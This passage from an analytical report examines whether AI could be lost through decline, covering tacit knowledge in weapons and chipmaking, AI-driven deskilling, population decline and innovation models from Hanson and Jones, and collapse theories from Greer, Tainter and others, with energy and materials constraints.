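The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi had already argued that this could happen to the whole weapon. For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they interviewed designers from the American weapons laboratories, who said that equations and computer programs could not settle whether a new design would work. That took judgement, which designers acquired over years of working beside experienced colleagues and seeing their own predictions tested.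 MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design work stopped and the designers died without successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been uninvented, because anyone who wanted one later would have to reinvent much of it.

The early history of the atomic bomb gives some support to the idea that building one takes tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by practice and can't fully write down. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still needed four years after the war to explode a copy. Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, but took more than five years from its decision in 1947. The Americans had taken about three years, starting without a design. These comparisons exaggerate the role of tacit knowledge, though, because both countries were recovering from the war and had to build reactors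 and plutonium plants before they could test a bomb.

An experiment at Livermore, one of the weapons laboratories, suggests that designing a nuclear bomb is easier than making one. Between 1964 and 1967, a few young physicists with no weapons experience designed a credible implosion bomb from published sources. They never had to build it, and the laboratory supplied results for the tests they proposed. A country starting again would have to run those tests itself, and would need people who could machine plutonium and cast high explosives.

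### Software and chips

The uninvention argument mostly fails for AI software, because a computer can run a program that nobody present understands, whereas a bomb designer's notes are useful only to somebody with the judgement to apply them. The programmer Andrej Karpathy has published nanoGPT, about 600 lines of code that train a language model equal to the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 in about four days on eight graphics processors. The code relies on a far larger body of other software, which is also public and easy to copy.

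Some of the skill of training very large models is tacit, and companies keep much of the rest secret. If that knowledge were lost, a later society would get worse models for a while. But it could relearn the skill by trial and error, because a small training run is cheap and gives a result within hours. Bomb designers, by contrast, could learn only from occasional nuclear tests, and the United States has not held one since 1992.

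FOGBANK is a much closer parallel for chipmaking. Chipmakers behave as if they do not fully understand their own processes. For decades, Intel has followed a policy called Copy Exactly, building new fabs to match the one where it developed the process, down to details with no known effect on the chips. If its engineers knew which details mattered, they would not need to copy the others. An archive of process recipes would have the same weakness as the records at Y-12, since it would include only what people had thought to record.

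Chipmakers measure and record far more than Y-12 did, and they practise constantly, often in several plants at once. A loss like FOGBANK's would therefore require production to stop for long enough that the staff dispersed. The industry's total workforce is a poor guide to how safe its skills are, because competing firms hide their methods from one another. The N in Henrich's equation would be the number of people learning one step of one company's process, which could be a few dozen for some steps.

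### Deskilling

AI may itself reduce the number of people who practise a skill, by doing the work for them. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced software to point out possible growths in the bowel. It compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall. The doctors had also each done more than 2,000 examinations, and three months seems a short time to lose such a skill, so they may just have become less watchful.

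Two randomised experiments give better evidence about beginners. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 mostly junior programmers learned an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. The AI group was not significantly faster, and it averaged 50 per cent in a test afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025), Turkish secondary-school pupils who had practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot later scored 17 per cent lower in an exam without it than pupils who had never had it. A version that gave hints and withheld answers largely avoided the harm.

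All three studies cover hours or months, so they can't show what happens over a generation. The larger effect may come through hiring. If companies stop taking on beginners because AI does the beginners' work, there will be few experts thirty years later, even if today's experts stay in practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Operators of automated systems get little practice, but they have to take over when something goes wrong, which is when the job needs the most skill.

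Restoring AI would require people who can program, run a power grid and keep a fab's machines in adjustment, but not people who can recognise an adenoma. Of the skills needed, programming is the most at risk because AI already does so much of it. It is also among the easiest to relearn, since a beginner with any working computer finds out at once whether a program runs. It would be worse if a fab's engineers had come to rely on AI to diagnose faults, and the AI and the supply of new chips failed together.

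### Storing skill in AI

AI might also keep skills that people lose. Copying a file of weights loses nothing, so in Henrich's equation both a and b are zero, and the skill stored in the file stays the same however few copies there are. A lasting record can help human learners too. Suppose each generation could copy the best practitioner who ever lived, not just the best one alive. If the record taught as well as a living master, the average learner in every generation would fall a − 0.577b below that master and no further.

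Few records teach that well, but a language model, even a small one on a salvaged laptop, can answer a mason's questions about mortar, which Vitruvius's book cannot. The hint-giving tutor in the Turkish schools suggests that AI can help people practise without doing the work for them. But a model learns from what people have written or recorded, and no document recorded the importance of FOGBANK's impurity. The details of advanced chipmaking are mostly trade secrets, so little about them will be in the training data of public models. A chipmaker could train a model on its own logs, but would probably guard the model as closely as the logs. Models also make mistakes, and once the human experts had gone, learners would discover an error only when a batch failed.

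A stored model could help people relearn chipmaking only while some of the old chips still worked. Archivists would have to print the instructions if they wanted them to outlast the chips.

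## Population decline and the end of innovation

A shrinking population could stop new inventions as well as cause old skills to be lost. Robin Hanson expects the world's population to peak in about thirty years and then fall, with the economy shrinking too. He forecasts a pause in innovation lasting centuries unless human-level AI arrives first.

### Why a shrinking economy would invent less

In *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that the rate of innovation follows the size of the world economy. People try the easiest and most valuable ideas first, so good ideas should get harder to find, but a richer world that knows more can also pursue ideas more easily. Hanson concludes that these two effects about cancel out, because growth has been roughly exponential apart from a few rare jumps to a faster rate. An economy that had shrunk to 30 per cent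 of its peak would innovate at no more than 30 per cent of its peak rate.

One reader replied that innovation would slow rather than halt, and people would indeed go on inventing things. But Hanson treats all innovation so far as proportional to all economic activity so far, and on that assumption their inventions would make less and less difference. If an economy doubles every 24 years, the latest 24 years account for about half of everything it has ever produced, so they produced roughly as much innovation as all of earlier history. In a shrinking economy, each year adds a smaller share to the total than the year before, and the share tends towards zero.

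Another reader thought that, with much better institutions, a tenth of today's population could produce more innovation than the world does now. Hanson is sceptical because firms and governments have long tried to promote innovation locally, without much success.

### How much innovation is left

To estimate how much innovation the world can still expect, Hanson compares two economies on Overcoming Bias. Both start out producing Y a year. One doubles every D years and the other halves every H years. Even over an infinite future, the shrinking economy produces only a finite total, which is YH/ln 2. In T years the growing economy produces (YD/ln 2)(2^(T/D) − 1). The two totals are equal when 2^(T/D) = 1 + H/D, which gives:

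T = D log2(1 + H/D)

So the shrinking economy will only ever invent as much as the growing one would in T years. Hanson adds the thirty years of growth he expects before the peak, which leaves the world 30 + D log2(1 + H/D) years of innovation at the growing economy's pace. He sets D to 23.9 years, the average doubling time of the world economy since 1980, and H to the halving time of the population, which depends on how many children women have.

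| Children per woman | Halving time H (years) | Innovation left (years at the familiar pace) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 30 | 58 |
| 1.48 | 60 | 73 |
| 1.68 | 120 | 92 |

The last fertility figure looks wrong. If a population needs 2.1 children per woman to stay level, as the other two rows imply, a rate of 1.68 halves it in about 93 years, which leaves 85 years of innovation. A halving time of 120 years needs a rate of about 1.77. The discrepancy has little effect on the result, which depends on H only through a logarithm. Quadrupling H raises the total from 58 to 92.

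Innovation would slow gradually, so these totals are not dates for when it would pause. With a halving time of 60 years, half of the innovation after the peak would arrive in the first 60 years and another quarter in the next 60. Hanson also says the totals are slightly too high because he assumes that the economy grows at full speed until the day it starts to shrink.

### When the population will peak

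Hanson's thirty years to peak population, counted from 2023, end in about 2053. The United Nations' central projection has a much later peak of 10.3 billion people in the mid-2080s, up from 8.2 billion in 2024, followed by a slight fall to 10.2 billion by 2100 (Foxen, *Growing or shrinking?*, 2024). *World Population Prospects 2024* (United Nations, 2024) puts the probability of a peak this century at 80 per cent, up from about 30 per cent a decade earlier. If the peak comes in 2084, each of Hanson's totals rises by about 31 years, to 89, 104 and 123 years.

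More recent evidence favours Hanson's date. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect the world's population to peak at about nine billion around 2056, according to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*. They calculate that keeping the population level takes 2.20 children per woman, a little above the usual 2.1 because death rates and sex ratios differ between countries. After correcting the UN's figures for the latest birth records, they find that the actual rate in 2026 is at most 2.19. They acknowledge that the gap is small and subject to measurement error, but the long-term trend in fertility is downward in 219 of the 236 countries and territories they studied, and Thailand's rate was already 0.87 in 2025.

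The UN has also been lowering its population projections. Its figure for the world in 2100 fell from 11.21 billion in the 2015 edition to 10.18 billion in the 2024 edition, and some countries have since fallen below the 2024 projections. China has 9.6 million fewer people than that edition projected, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026). The UN expected about 1.05 million births in Turkey in 2026, but the country recorded only 895,374 in 2025, according to Sözcü's *Doğum oranında Hindistan Çin'e fark attı*.

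In the UN's low scenario, which is close to Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's forecast, the world population peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053 and falls to 7.0 billion by 2100. This drop of about a fifth in 47 years is slower than in any of Hanson's three cases. The decline would probably speed up, though, as the large older generations died.

Whether the decline then lasts for centuries depends on whether fertility recovers. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick write that "nothing in an economy pushes fertility back to 2.1" in their abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) reproduces. They conjecture that modern life itself keeps fertility low by making a third child expensive and childlessness cheap. In their concluding remarks, which Sawyer (2026) reposted in *New Paper*, they guess that fertility will settle near 1 in East Asia, 1.2 in Latin America and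 1.5 in northern Europe, but add that AI, or a change in who makes up the population, could alter all of this. Their guesses fall within the range of Hanson's first two cases.

### Growth theory with a falling population

The economist Charles Jones reached a similar result with standard models of economic growth. The simplest model that Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, considers has knowledge (A) growing at a rate proportional to population (N), which shrinks by a constant fraction η each year:

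growth rate of A = αN, where N = N0 e^(−ηt)

The growth rate therefore falls towards zero, and income per person levels off at e^(g/η) times its starting value, where g is the initial growth rate of income. If g and η are both 1 per cent a year, income per person ends up at about 2.7 times its starting value. Jones calls this the Empty Planet result, because living standards stagnate while the population vanishes.

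His second model allows for ideas getting harder to find as knowledge accumulates:

growth rate of A = α N^λ A^(−β)

Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ is below 1 if researchers partly duplicate each other's work. With values of β from case studies of industries and the same 1 per cent rates, income levels off only 60 to 90 per cent above its starting value.

Jones and Hanson give similar estimates of how much growth is left. A population that shrinks by 1 per cent a year halves in 69 years, and for that halving time Hanson's formula gives 47 years of innovation after the peak. In Jones's second model, a rise of 60 to 90 per cent equals 47 to 64 years of growth at the initial rate. His first model gives 100 years. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both assume that people produce ideas in rough proportion to their number.

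Hanson expects innovation to restart once fertility has recovered and the economy has grown back, but in Jones's models the stagnation can be permanent. Even a hypothetical planner who chooses the best possible birth rate can act too late in these models. Once productivity growth has dropped below about 0.1 per cent a year, additional people contribute so little new knowledge that the planner lets the population dwindle.

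Jones says his results are not a forecast. His main models assume that people never forget anything, so a shrinking world keeps the living standards it has reached. If knowledge decayed at a constant rate, as the harder crafts do in Henrich's model of small populations, living standards would fall. Whether knowledge is lost matters more for the survival of AI than whether innovation ends, because a world that has stopped inventing can still use the technology it already has.

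### Whether fewer births mean less innovation

Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, dispute the link between births and growth, arguing that when young workers become scarce, firms invent and buy machines to replace them. NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026) summarises their comparison of countries between 1950 and 2020. Countries with one fewer birth per 100 people in 1950 had about 26 per cent higher output per worker in 2020. Their total output was not significantly lower, despite having fewer workers. Countries with low birth rates also held more patents for labour-saving technology.

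This is good evidence that an economy doesn't have to shrink as fast as its workforce, but it doesn't show what happens when the population of the whole world falls. The world's population roughly tripled over those seventy years, so a country with few births could still buy or copy inventions from elsewhere. Jones makes this point about his own models, in which the relevant population is that of all the countries that produce ideas. If every country has too few young people, each can still automate, but the world has fewer inventors to design the machines.

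Japan's experience suggests that an economy can keep growing while its working-age population shrinks. Qazinform reports that Japan's output per working-age adult grew by 1.33 per cent a year from 1991 to 2023, while its total output grew by 0.79 per cent. A population that halves every 60 years shrinks by about 1.15 per cent a year, so if output per adult grew as fast as Japan's, the world economy would still grow slightly. Hanson accepts that the economy could peak later than the population and might at first fall more slowly. He would add that Japan benefited from other countries' inventions, and that the whole world could not do the same.

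### Ten fallen civilisations

Hanson also has a historical argument for a fall in population, which doesn't depend on fertility. *This Too Shall Pass*, on Overcoming Bias, lists ten past civilisations: Rome, the Maya, the Khmer, Han China, Byzantium, Mesopotamia, the Inca, the Aztecs, Egypt and the Indus valley. The median decline was more than 80 per cent, and the median time from peak to trough was about two and a half centuries. A similar fall now would leave about 1.6 billion people, roughly the world's population in 1900. The population would halve about every 108 years, near the slow end of the range in Hanson's formula.

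The world as a whole has a much more reassuring record. The Black Death, its worst documented fall, killed about 16 per cent of the world's people. Hanson explains both records with one model, in which civilisations rise and fall at different times, so the world total can keep growing even though each civilisation eventually collapses. But the largest civilisation has made up a growing share of the total, and today there is only one, so no other can make up for its fall.

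Some of Hanson's readers thought ten cases were too few. He replies that human groups of every size, from the smallest bands to empires, rise and fall. That supports the idea that large societies eventually decline, but not a figure of 80 per cent. The sample is also biased towards large declines, because it consists of famous fallen civilisations. Invaders who brought new diseases destroyed two of the ten, the Aztecs and the Inca, and Hanson concedes that outside invasion is the one common explanation much less likely to apply today. The measurements are uncertain too. China's registered population fell from about 56 million in 157 to about 16 million in 280, but much of that drop probably came from officials losing track of people who were still alive.

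The claim that today's world is a single civilisation is harder to judge. Hanson defines a civilisation by whether its parts rise and fall together, which he thinks depends more on trade, travel and talk than on having one ruler. The modern world fits that definition fairly well. One reader objected that past civilisations rose by taking wealth from rivals and fell when rivals took it back, so their history may be a poor guide to a civilisation without rivals.

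Hanson thinks the lack of rival cultures makes things worse. In Nothing Human's *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he says the world of 1700 had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, most of them near the edge of survival. A culture that adopted a harmful custom shrank, and its neighbours absorbed it. Nation states then merged these cultures into one or two hundred, and in the last century the world's elites came to share a single culture on many important questions. A harmful custom such as having too few children can now spread everywhere, with no healthier neighbour to replace the people who adopt it. This may be right, but nobody can check it against the ten civilisations, because they all had neighbours.

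### Who would inherit a shrinking world

Hanson doesn't expect the decline to last forever, because some groups still have large families and most of their children stay in the group. The Amish, a Christian community who limit their use of modern technology, number about 400,000 in North America and have been doubling roughly every twenty years. At that rate, there would be about 1.6 billion of them in 240 years. Jones mentions the ultra-Orthodox Jews of Israel, whose fertility has been above seven children per woman in recent decades, and he treats the growth of such groups as one way his models could fail.

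In *Are We A Tower of Babel?*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson asks what these heirs would keep of modern civilisation. He expects them to see its decline as God's punishment for human ambition, like the fall of Babel in the Bible. They would remain wary of technologies that "play God", including radical life extension and "full human-level AI". They might welcome new materials, new energy sources and even space colonies, as long as small communities could stay independent. He thinks this independence has helped the Amish keep their birth rate high, while the Mormons built a strong central organisation and lost their high birth rate.

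Readers of Overcoming Bias raised two good objections. The first is that people leave such groups, so the low-fertility culture could survive by recruiting their children. Suppose that women in the fertile groups have six children each, that 15 per cent of the children leave, and that those who leave have 1.48 children per woman, like everyone else outside. The fertile groups then grow quickly, but after enough generations the outsiders settle at about a fifth of the population, or about 44 per cent if a third of the children leave. In a world of several billion, either share would be plenty of people to keep modern technology going.

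The other objection is that these groups depend on the society around them. Most Amish no longer farm but work in trades that rely on American industry for materials and customers, and on the American government to keep the peace. If they became the majority, they would have to run the factories themselves, and one reader predicted that this would change their culture as it had changed the Puritans'. The same reader expected them to split into warring factions, and those that adopted modern weapons to win. High-fertility groups also differ from one another. Ultra-Orthodox Jews live in dense cities, and Hanson's argument doesn't show that they would share Amish views on machines.

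### From a pause to the loss of AI

Hanson predicts that population will fall and innovation will pause, but he does not predict that AI will disappear. During such a pause, people can keep making the chips they already know how to make, and in Jones's main models they would do so indefinitely.

For AI to be lost, the economy would have to become too small to support chipmaking. Hanson argues that this could happen because a growing economy accepts high fixed costs, such as an expensive factory, to lower the cost of each item. When the economy shrinks, fewer customers share those costs, so it returns to smaller, less efficient methods. It either keeps patching its complex systems at rising expense or drops them. Aiyar and colleagues explained the loss of Roman techniques in much the same way. Chip factories are an obvious candidate for such a loss because most of their costs are fixed.

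Even so, an 80 per cent fall in population might not be enough for AI to be lost. If income per person stayed where it is now, 1.6 billion people would produce about as much as the whole world did in the early 1970s, when Intel was already selling microprocessors. They would also start with today's knowledge. They might well have to give up the most advanced chips, whose makers need customers all over the world, but they could probably keep making simpler ones that can run small AI models. AI would be lost only if every region stopped making even these simpler chips and the old machines wore out before anyone started again.

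The heirs' religious views would not necessarily lead them to abandon all AI. Hanson expects them to distrust human-level AI, but a farmer who rejects an artificial mind might still want a phone that can diagnose a sick plant. If they banned human-level AI and kept the rest, AI would persist in a weaker form.

### AI in place of the missing researchers

The argument fails if AI can do the missing people's work. In Jones's equations, N stands for whoever produces ideas, so it need not fall with the human population if machines can do research. Cold Takes' *past and future of economic growth paper*, a summary of growth theory that draws on Jones, adds that with enough automation the equations produce runaway growth instead of stagnation. Sumner's *Fertility and the AI event horizon* describes three possible futures: AI progress slows dramatically, robots with human-level intelligence take over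 almost all jobs, or superintelligence changes the world in ways we can't imagine. Hanson's pause belongs to the first.

Some of the best evidence on how far AI has got comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on the company's use of its own agents, programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions. In October the agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success varied a good deal with the kind of work:

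| Kind of work | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing software to run finished models | 25% |

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from a change in which tasks researchers hand over. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that the agents still struggle to plan experiments, and that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix. It is also unclear whether the agents are cheap. The median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October at list prices, though OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower.

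Hanson's argument depends more on where new ideas come from than on how many routine tasks get done. Infobae reports that the researchers who trained GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's programming agent. One said that Codex had supplied key insights, and another that an idea started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later-stage training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. But in an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

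OpenAI is also an unusually favourable place for AI to do research, since everything happens on computers and the staff know the tools well. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses workplace data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work than popular forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. To prevent Hanson's pause, machines would have to replace workers throughout the economy, not just in AI research. The economist Tyler Cowen, writing in The Free Press, imagines billions of AI agents alongside a shrinking human population, but still expects many jobs to need people, especially physical ones. Fabs, mines and power stations have many such jobs.

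Timing is the weakest part of Hanson's case. In 2023 he thought it would be "quite a challenge" to reach human-level AI before the pause. AI has since improved in a matter of months, while population changes over decades. In September OpenAI said it was still aiming to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If OpenAI missed that date by twenty years, it would still have built one before the world's population peaked, even on the UN's low projection.

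## Energy, raw materials and the cost of upkeep

Machines that did the work of the missing researchers would still need electricity, metal and repairs. John Michael Greer, who has written about the decline of industrial society for about twenty years, thinks civilisations fall because the cost of repairs forces them to abandon much of what they have built. He expects computers to be among the things abandoned.

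### How upkeep can outrun production

Greer calls the worst form of this process *catabolic collapse*, after catabolism, the breakdown of tissue in a living body. *How Civilizations Fall* (2005) uses four variables to describe any society. Resources (R) are whatever the society could use but hasn't yet, such as unmined ore, fertile soil and discoveries its scientists have yet to make. Capital (C) is everything it has already put to work and can use again, including fields, tools, roads, institutions, skilled people and technical knowledge. Waste (W) is whatever it has used up. Production (P) turns resources and existing capital into new capital and waste.

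Capital turns into waste in two ways. Production wears some of it out, which Greer writes as W(p), and some decays whether anyone uses it or not, which he writes as W(c). The sum of the two is M(p), the amount of new capital that the society has to produce each year just to stay where it is. If C(p) is the amount it actually produces, there are three possibilities:

C(p) = M(p): steady state

C(p) > M(p): expansion

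C(p) < M(p): contraction

Expansion reinforces itself for a while because new capital helps produce more capital. But upkeep tends to grow faster than production, since all capital decays and only some of it is productive at any one time.

Once a society starts to contract, its fate depends on whether it uses its scarcest essential resource faster than nature, new discoveries and substitutes replace it. If replacement keeps pace, the society has what Greer calls a maintenance crisis. It loses buildings, people and knowledge, which lowers its upkeep, while production holds up fairly well because the resource keeps arriving. Eventually production and upkeep balance again. If the society uses the resource faster than it is replaced, it risks a depletion crisis. Each tonne of ore then takes more capital to extract, just when capital is running short. In a process called catabolic collapse, production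 can fall faster than upkeep until most of the capital is gone.

Greer gives no numbers, but an invented society shows the difference. Suppose it has 100 units of capital, 5 per cent of its capital wears out each year, and K units of capital produce 0.4√K new units a year. In the first year it produces 4 units but needs 5 for upkeep, so its capital shrinks. If it relies on a renewable resource, its capital settles at 64 units, where production and upkeep are both 3.2 units a year. If it depends on a mine instead, suppose a given amount of capital produces 1 per cent less each year as the ore gets poorer. The level at which production would match upkeep then keeps falling, and the society's capital keeps shrinking without ever reaching it.

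| Year | Capital with a renewable resource | Capital with a depleting mine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 73 | 51 |
| 100 | 67 | 21 |
| 200 | 64 | 3 |

Sudden destruction can lead to a recovery. If a war in the first year destroyed half of the capital, the remaining 50 units would produce 2.8 a year and need only 2.5, so the society would start to grow again. If it relied on the mine, it would grow for only about ten years before poorer ore made it decline again. Greer sees the same decline in steps in the western Roman Empire, where each crisis ended in a period of stability at a lower level. On his blog Ecosophia, he says civilisations generally take one to three centuries to fall this way, with partial recoveries between crises. The seven collapses listed in his paper took from 100 to 550 years, with a median of 163.

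Some societies avoid collapse or recover from it. The eastern Roman Empire, which had three times the revenue of the western half and less than half as much northern frontier to defend, outlasted it by nearly a thousand years. In *Surviving Catabolic Collapse*, Greer attributes China's recovery from three dark ages to a system of rice farming that returned nutrients to the soil. He thinks modern industry will do worse because it runs on nonrenewable fuel and ore. His theory therefore gives no reason to expect the end of AI if industry can switch to resources that last.

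Greer admits that the lack of measurements is also a weakness of the theory. His single variable for "capital" covers both power stations and priesthoods, so nobody can tell whether a country's production has fallen below what it needs for upkeep until the country is visibly breaking down.

### Complexity as the cause

Greer was partly answering the anthropologist Joseph Tainter, whose *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) offers a different explanation. Tainter argued that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, adding officials, specialists, rules and equipment. The first additions bring large benefits, but later ones require more resources and achieve less. Eventually the society has no reserves left, and a shock it would once have survived breaks it into simpler parts. Tainter defined collapse as taking no more than a few decades, but Greer objects that most of Tainter's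 own examples took centuries.

In *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (2018), Ugo Bardi and colleagues tried to model Tainter's idea mathematically. Their model treats society as a food chain in which stocks of energy feed on one another, with a natural resource at the bottom and a "bureaucracy", which stands for complexity, further up. It produces several kinds of decline, some fast enough to count as collapse. Production follows a strongly curved path when plotted against bureaucracy, and the paper takes this as support for Tainter. The support is limited, because a society that runs down its resource will decline however few officials it has. Historical data can't settle the question yet either. *A dynamic network model of societal complexity and resilience* (2021), which presents another model based on Tainter, notes that evidence on how complexity changes over time is scarce.

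Girard, Rio and Couillet (2025), in *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth*, apply Tainter's theory to digital technology, which has perhaps the most complicated supply chain of any industry. They point to falling returns in mining: the average copper ore contained 1.8 per cent metal at the start of the twentieth century and 0.8 per cent at the start of the twenty-first. (They give these figures in kilograms per tonne, which must be a slip.) Miners therefore have to dig up more than twice as much ore for each kilogram of copper. But copper was cheaper in 2000 than in 1900, after inflation, because mining methods had improved faster than ore quality had fallen.

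Girard and colleagues have doubts about the comparison themselves. Tainter studied much smaller societies than today's global economy, and he accepted that innovation can postpone the point at which returns fall. He also thought a new source of energy could support further complexity. They rule this out for computing on the grounds that humanity has already crossed six of the nine "planetary boundaries", a set of estimated limits on environmental damage. Crossing those limits is a good reason to worry about burning more coal, but it doesn't show that solar power can't supply the energy for chips.

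Their explanation of why people find it hard to give up digital technology is more convincing. Anyone who goes without it loses touch with friends, employers and the state, and each new user makes the network more valuable to the rest. They see this as an obstacle to a planned retreat from computing, but it is also a reason to expect a society in decline to give up many other things first.

### Whether AI would pay its way

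In *The Future is a Foreign Country*, Greer expects production of today's hardware to end once the industrial system behind it is no longer profitable, since village workshops could not obtain the materials or machinery. People would keep using the old equipment, which might give them time to invent something simpler. He is open to mechanical computers made of plywood disks, though he had never seen a working one.

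Greer makes a similar case about the internet in *The Death of the Internet* (Resilience, 2015), which describes what this report calls disuse followed by loss. He argued that investors and cheap loans were covering much of the cost, so users had little idea what their free services cost to run. When that money ran out, the internet would have to compete with libraries, newspapers and radio, which a single town can afford to run. He imagined that by 2065 a remnant might connect government agencies, the armed forces and a few universities, with email for the very rich.

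AI is open to the same objection, because investors are again paying for capacity ahead of profits. In *What Happens If AI Hits An Energy Wall?*, Krugman asks whether the profits will arrive soon enough to justify the spending, and whether companies will stop building when they can't get enough electricity. A crash could ruin many of them, but it would also leave many chips for sale to anyone who could use them more cheaply. After the internet crash of 2000, the surviving companies took over the bankrupt ones' cables, and the network kept growing. The general economic contraction that Greer believed was already under way in 2015 has not happened, although 2065 is still decades away.

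His opinion of language models has dated faster. On Ecosophia he calls them "stochastic parrots", a phrase from the linguist Emily Bender, and says that they can handle less than 3 per cent of real business tasks and do very badly at anything new. OpenAI reports far higher success rates for its own agents, and although those are for research tasks rather than typical business ones, 3 per cent is no longer a fair summary. As for new problems, in November OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, one of the best-known open questions in optimisation. Sophie Huiberts, an optimisation researcher, discussed it in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026).

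In *Cognitive Collapse*, Greer adds that language models can't check their output against the real world, so they will drift into gibberish. Models do deteriorate if developers train them repeatedly on the unfiltered output of earlier models. But developers can train them on tasks where a computer tests the answer by running a program or checking a proof. The Hirsch disproof passed Lean, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical argument. Greer is right that models invent facts and that some users have talked themselves into delusions with a chatbot's help.

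Greer's forecast of decline could still be right, since a machine that proves theorems can still be too expensive to run. He counts bureaucracies as capital that needs upkeep, and he suspects that governments and companies will use AI mainly as an excuse to get rid of office staff. But if AI can really do much of the staff's work for less, it reduces the upkeep a society needs. A government short of money would then have good reason to keep its AI running while it stopped maintaining other things.

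### Zombie technologies

Halloy and colleagues argue from physics that industrial technology can't last, however useful it is. Earth gains and loses almost no matter, so people have to manage with the atoms already here. Energy does arrive from outside, as sunlight. About 10^16 watts of it reach the ground, a thousand times the 10^13 watts that all the world's machines use. But sunlight is spread thinly, so replacing a large (one-gigawatt) fossil-fuel power station takes 10 to 100 square kilometres of solar panels.

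Industry extracts metals from concentrated ore and leaves them scattered in waste. A single steel alloy can contain up to 20 elements, many in trace amounts, and separating them takes a lot of energy and is sometimes impossible. Most of the 56 elements that industry actively extracts will reach peak production before 2100, according to forecasts cited by Halloy and colleagues, and copper could do so within 30 to 50 years.

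They use the name *zombie technologies* for those that keep spreading although they have no long-term future. Such technologies share five features:

- they depend on finite stocks of energy
- they depend on finite stocks of materials
- they need more concentrated power than their surroundings can supply
- they overload natural cycles, such as those of carbon and nitrogen
- they wear out quickly and are hard to recycle

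Electronics fit this description well. Halloy and colleagues also apply it to energy-transition equipment, such as electric cars and solar farms, because it needs large quantities of mined metal. They think technologies that last for millennia would have to be slow, low-powered and made mostly of the common elements found in living things. They want humanity to deliberately reduce its use of energy and materials.

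Michel and Frenkiel, who propose to run their university's computing on discarded equipment, take up the zombie idea and add an argument about the climate. As of June 2025, the world could emit only another 130 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and still have an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. It was emitting about 42 billion tonnes a year. Digital technology accounted for 2.1 to 3.9 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions, and its energy use and emissions grew by 6 to 9 per cent a year from 2015 to 2019, before the boom in generative AI. Michel and Frenkiel calculate that even keeping digital technology's emissions constant would be incompatible with the Paris climate agreement.

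Their unusually practical plan is to link discarded workstations with old servers and smartphones, and to power them partly with second-hand solar panels. The switch to Windows 11 alone will make their university discard at least 150 workstations, about a tenth of those its central IT department manages. The system would provide email, file storage, a wiki and some simple AI, although they don't wish to promote AI. It would drop services when electricity runs short, so someone will have to decide whether to shut down the mail server or the AI. Some of the workstations have graphics cards from 2009 with 512 megabytes of memory. At half a byte per weight, one card could hold a model of just under a billion weights, with little memory left for running it.

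Michel and Frenkiel's "bound to decline" is more a demand than a forecast. The carbon budget shows that countries must cut emissions to meet their own target, but they may miss it. A limit on emissions is also not a limit on computing, and Michel and Frenkiel expect their data centre to emit very little because French electricity is already low in carbon.

### How much electricity AI needs

In early 2025, data centres used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity and 4 to 5 per cent of America's. AI accounted for roughly a quarter of that use. The share has risen since, and the International Energy Agency expected data centres to reach nearly 3 per cent of world demand by 2030. These figures leave out the energy used to make steel, cement, cables and chips. Kolasi says in *The Global Energy and Emissions Footprint of AI Diffusion* that nobody has yet produced a rigorous estimate for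 the whole supply chain.

Long-range forecasts of computing's electricity use have a poor record. McKibben, in *Hey Grok, What's a Waste of Energy?*, quotes the energy analyst Amory Lovins, who recalls that in 1999 the American coal industry said information technology would need half of the country's electricity by 2020. That forecast was too high by a factor of ten or more, largely because computers became much more efficient.

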